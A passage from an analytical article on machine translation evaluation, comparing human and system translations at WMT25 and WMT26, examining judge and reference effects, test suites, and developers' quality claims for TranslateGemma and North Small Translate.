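| English to Japanese | Translators or linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 | +3.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Expert crowd | 78.5 | 77.0 | +1.5 |
| English to Maasai | Expert crowd | 9.6 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
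| English to Bhojpuri | Expert crowd | 92.6 | 94.9 | −2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | University group | 90.1 | 92.9 | −2.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | Expert crowd | 87.3 | 90.3 | −3.0 |
| English to Czech | University group | 84.5 | 88.7 | −4.2 |
| English to Serbian | Expert crowd | 88.7 | 94.2 | −5.5 |
| English to Chinese | Translators or linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 | −6.3 |
| Czech to German | University group | 82.8 | 90.7 | −7.9 |
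| English to Russian | Expert crowd | 70.5 | 83.4 | −12.9 |

Professional translators judged the other two pairs with MQM, where fewer error points are better. In Japanese to Chinese, the human translation had 3.5 points and Gemini had 4.4. In English to Korean, the human translation had 1.9 points and tied with two systems. Overall, the human translation was in the winning cluster in six of 15 pairs and won alone in five. One passage in the findings gives the Icelandic lead as 20 points, but the ranking table gives 9.9.

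### Strong systems, weak references or lenient judges?

The six wins out of 15 could mean that machines now translate better than most professionals, or that WMT's human translations were poor. The evidence differs between languages.

In Bhojpuri and in Czech to Ukrainian, the human translations scored over 90 and Gemini scored higher, which suggests that it is a strong system. The Czech to Ukrainian result is especially notable because the translators had the advantage of working from hand-corrected transcripts of the speech clips, while the systems received uncorrected transcripts along with the recordings.

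The Russian reference looks weak. Nine systems scored higher than this human translation. Before the human evaluation, the organisers had two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, score 13 references, and the Russian one got the lowest average, 69.7. Ten systems beat the reference in Chinese, and eight did in Czech to German. So many systems, some of them fairly small, are unlikely to all translate better than a careful professional.

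The LLM judges gave the human references an average score of 78.0 in the six language pairs where the reference reached the winning cluster and 77.4 in the other seven that the judges scored, so these scores do not show that references were generally weaker where they lost. This is only a rough check, since such scores are not strictly comparable across languages. Command A also seems to underrate Icelandic, where it scored the reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, although human annotators ranked that reference first.

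The result may depend as much on the judges as on the translations. When professional translators or linguists did the judging, the human translation reached the winning cluster in five of six language pairs. When the judges were a paid expert crowd or a group of linguists, researchers and students at Charles University, it did so in one of nine. This matches the WMT20 study by Freitag and colleagues, in which professionals ranked human translations much higher than other annotators did. However, each group judged different languages. Some of the professionals worked on Icelandic and Estonian, where the systems are weaker, so expertise may not explain the whole pattern.

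In the language pairs judged with ESA, annotators averaged about 70 seconds per segment both where the human translation won and where it lost, so speed does not explain the difference. But some pairs had very few annotators. One person judged all of English to Czech, and another is the only annotator listed for Czech to German.

A re-annotation of Serbian translations supports several of these explanations. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions. The researcher found that the official annotators had missed words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as errors.

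| Translation | Official score | New score | Words marked as errors, official | Words marked as errors, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 87.4 | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Human | 86.8 | 86.9 | 19.2% | 7.8% |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 86.4 | 85.8 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8 | 82.8 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude 4 | 85.9 | 63.2 | 9.1% | 15.2% |

The human translation rose from third to second place among the nine, and its gap with Gemini narrowed from 2.5 points to 0.5. GPT-4.1 lost 11 points and Claude 4 lost 23. The researcher also marked especially natural, idiomatic passages, which made up 4.2 per cent of the words in the human translation, 3.6 per cent in Gemini's, 1.0 per cent in GPT-4.1's and 0.3 per cent in Claude's. ESA gives no credit for such passages, so a plain translation without errors can outscore a more idiomatic one with a few errors.

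Kocmi and colleagues consider Gemini clearly better than the human translation in Serbian even after this check. The evidence for that is thin, because the check used one annotator and 40 documents, and the two scores differed by half a point. The check does show that Gemini came close to a professional translation, and that the official scores overstated how many other systems came close.

WMT's translators are professionals, but their work is not checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published novel. A win at WMT25 therefore shows that a system can match an ordinary commissioned translation, but WMT25 did not test whether any system can match the best work human translators can do.

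### Speech and languages with little data

Speech was the hardest domain. For translation from English into the 11 languages other than Maasai, the best entry in each language averaged 82.8 on speech and 94.5 on fiction. Estonian had the largest gap, with 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. Errors in the automatic transcripts probably account for much of this.

The high scores for fiction do not mean that literary translation is solved. The organisers had not selected the story for difficulty, and annotators were looking for errors, but a translation without errors can still lose the author's voice.

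The results for Maasai show why a comparison with humans is not enough to call translation solved. Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, a statistically significant difference, so by the usual rule the machine was better than a person. Both scores mean that annotators considered the translations almost worthless. Many systems wrote in Swahili instead, an unrelated language that many Maasai speakers also know. The correlation between annotators was only 0.17, so it is doubtful that the scores measure quality.

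A system can be among the best in most languages and still fail in another that its developers list. In Egyptian Arabic, systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Arabic readers would understand it, but the task asked for the dialect. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0 and Gemini 60.6, but Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had come first in the automatic ranking, scored 3.2.

### What the WMT25 test suites found

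An average score can hide a weakness that affects only a few sentences. Six research teams therefore added test suites to the 2025 round.

One test set contained 1,000 first-person product reviews in English. The English "I bought it" does not reveal the writer's gender, but Russian requires either *kupil* (a man) or *kupila* (a woman). Most systems used the masculine form more often, and none used the feminine more often overall. Seven systems for Russian and seven for Serbian appeared balanced, but only because they used more masculine forms for some products and more feminine forms for others.

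Another test used 465 hand-written items to check English to Russian translation on 55 linguistic difficulties of the kind that translation students practise. Even the best systems sometimes copied English word order, used the wrong verb form, or translated a set phrase word for word. Sports vocabulary was a problem in Icelandic, where a wrong term can make a report on a chess or football match unintelligible.

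A test suite of informal Reddit posts shows that test suites can have their own weaknesses. Human annotators ranked Gemini first in Russian, but it came 13th on this test, where Shy-hunyuan-MT came first. The suite scored outputs with CometKiwi, which sometimes rewarded systems for copying a spelling such as "mooooorreeee" instead of translating it. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had also trained it with a related metric, xCOMET. Gemini's low rank is therefore weak evidence that it handles informal text badly.

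### Human translation at WMT26

Kanojia and colleagues used the human scores that the WMT26 organisers released to calculate a ranking for 16 of the 23 directions. It is not the official ranking, because the released data do not include the organisers' method for averaging the scores.

Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first of 44 entries, whether each segment or each document counted equally. Machine translations corrected by people ranked second when each document counted equally, but eighth, behind six competing systems, when each segment did. The choice matters because annotators scored each speech transcript as one segment but split a software document into as many as 37, so counting by segment gives software more weight relative to speech.

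Human translation was included in only six of the 16 directions, and annotators judged different texts for different entries, so its first place does not prove that people translated better than the best systems. Comparing both with the pseudo-references suggests that they were close. Human translations from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than the pseudo-references on shared segments, and the six strongest systems, which include Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored 5.9 points higher on average, though on a larger set of texts and languages.

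Kim and colleagues used an LLM judge, which ranked translations from scratch only 13th on average. Human annotators rated them much higher.

Texts with video or screenshots were still harder to translate than plain text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on them and 88.6 on the others. Annotators compared the translations with the video or image, while many systems worked only from a transcript.

WMT's test suites continued for an eighth year, and their authors could now specify the prompt and add language directions from outside the main task. The programme published by Machine Translate lists eight papers, on subjects including Korean game texts, legal terms in different varieties of German, Icelandic syntax, and whether systems translating from Turkish assume that workers are men. These subjects show where researchers still expect systems to fail.

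### TranslateGemma: "competitive" with a larger model

Model developers now seldom claim human parity outright. They more often claim that a model is as good as a larger one or the best in its class. Like claims of human parity, these claims depend on the choice of texts, judges and tests.

Google describes its tuned 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma as competitive with the untuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The MetricX and COMET scores on WMT24++ fit that description, but professional translators' judgments don't fit it in most of the ten translation directions they assessed.

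The WMT26 results are another reason to be cautious about the automatic scores. Kanojia and colleagues ran seven model families on the test, including the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma, and selected translations mainly with MetricX. The table compares each family's average MetricX score across all its translations of the documents with the human scores for the selected translations.

| Model family | MetricX (lower is better) | Human score (higher is better) |
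|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |

Google used MetricX as a reward in training TranslateGemma. MetricX gave TranslateGemma the highest score of the seven model families, but people scored TranslateGemma's selected translations about 25 points lower than those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

The human scores in each row are for different documents, but the documents where a specialised open model had been selected were not harder, since Gemini's own competition entry scored about the same on them as on the rest. The prompts may explain part of the gap. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 ran with their own standard prompts, while the general models received the WMT26 instructions on style and format, which annotators took into account. The result is therefore a reason for caution about relying on MetricX for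 this model, but it is not a fair measure of how well the model translates ordinary text.

### North Small Translate: "top" across 50 languages

Cohere makes a broader claim in its paper on North Small Translate. Kocmi and colleagues write that the model achieves "top MT performance across 50 languages" among models with under a trillion parameters, without compute-intensive reasoning. Their summary table includes two general tests of translation quality, both scored automatically.

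| System | GEMBA, WMT26 | xCOMET, WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81.6 | 78.3 |
| DeepL | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Command A+ | 76.5 | 81.0 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 |

The model comes first on WMT26, where an LLM judge scored the translations, but this result can't support a claim about all 50 languages the model covers. WMT26 has only 23 directions, and some of its target languages, such as Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh, are not among the 50.

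WMT24++ covers far more of these languages, and on it North Small Translate scores below DeepL, Command A+ and Google Translate. DeepL and Google do not disclose the size of their systems, so those systems may fall outside the class. Command A+ is certainly in it, since it is Cohere's own general model and has the same 218 billion parameters as North Small Translate. Its lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that it translates better, but North Small Translate still does not have the top score in its class on this test.

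The two tests may disagree because they used different kinds of grader. Cohere used an LLM judge to filter the training translations, keeping those that scored at least 70 on GEMBA, and again as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model may have learned to produce translations that such judges score highly. Cohere found that reinforcement learning made translation worse in a few languages with little data, because the judge was weak in them. It added another training step to correct this.

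The table supports the narrower claim that North Small Translate got the highest score from one LLM judge among the systems Cohere compared, on the WMT26 directions tested. To claim the top place across 50 languages, Cohere would need results for each language from a grader unlike the one used in training, preferably professional translators.
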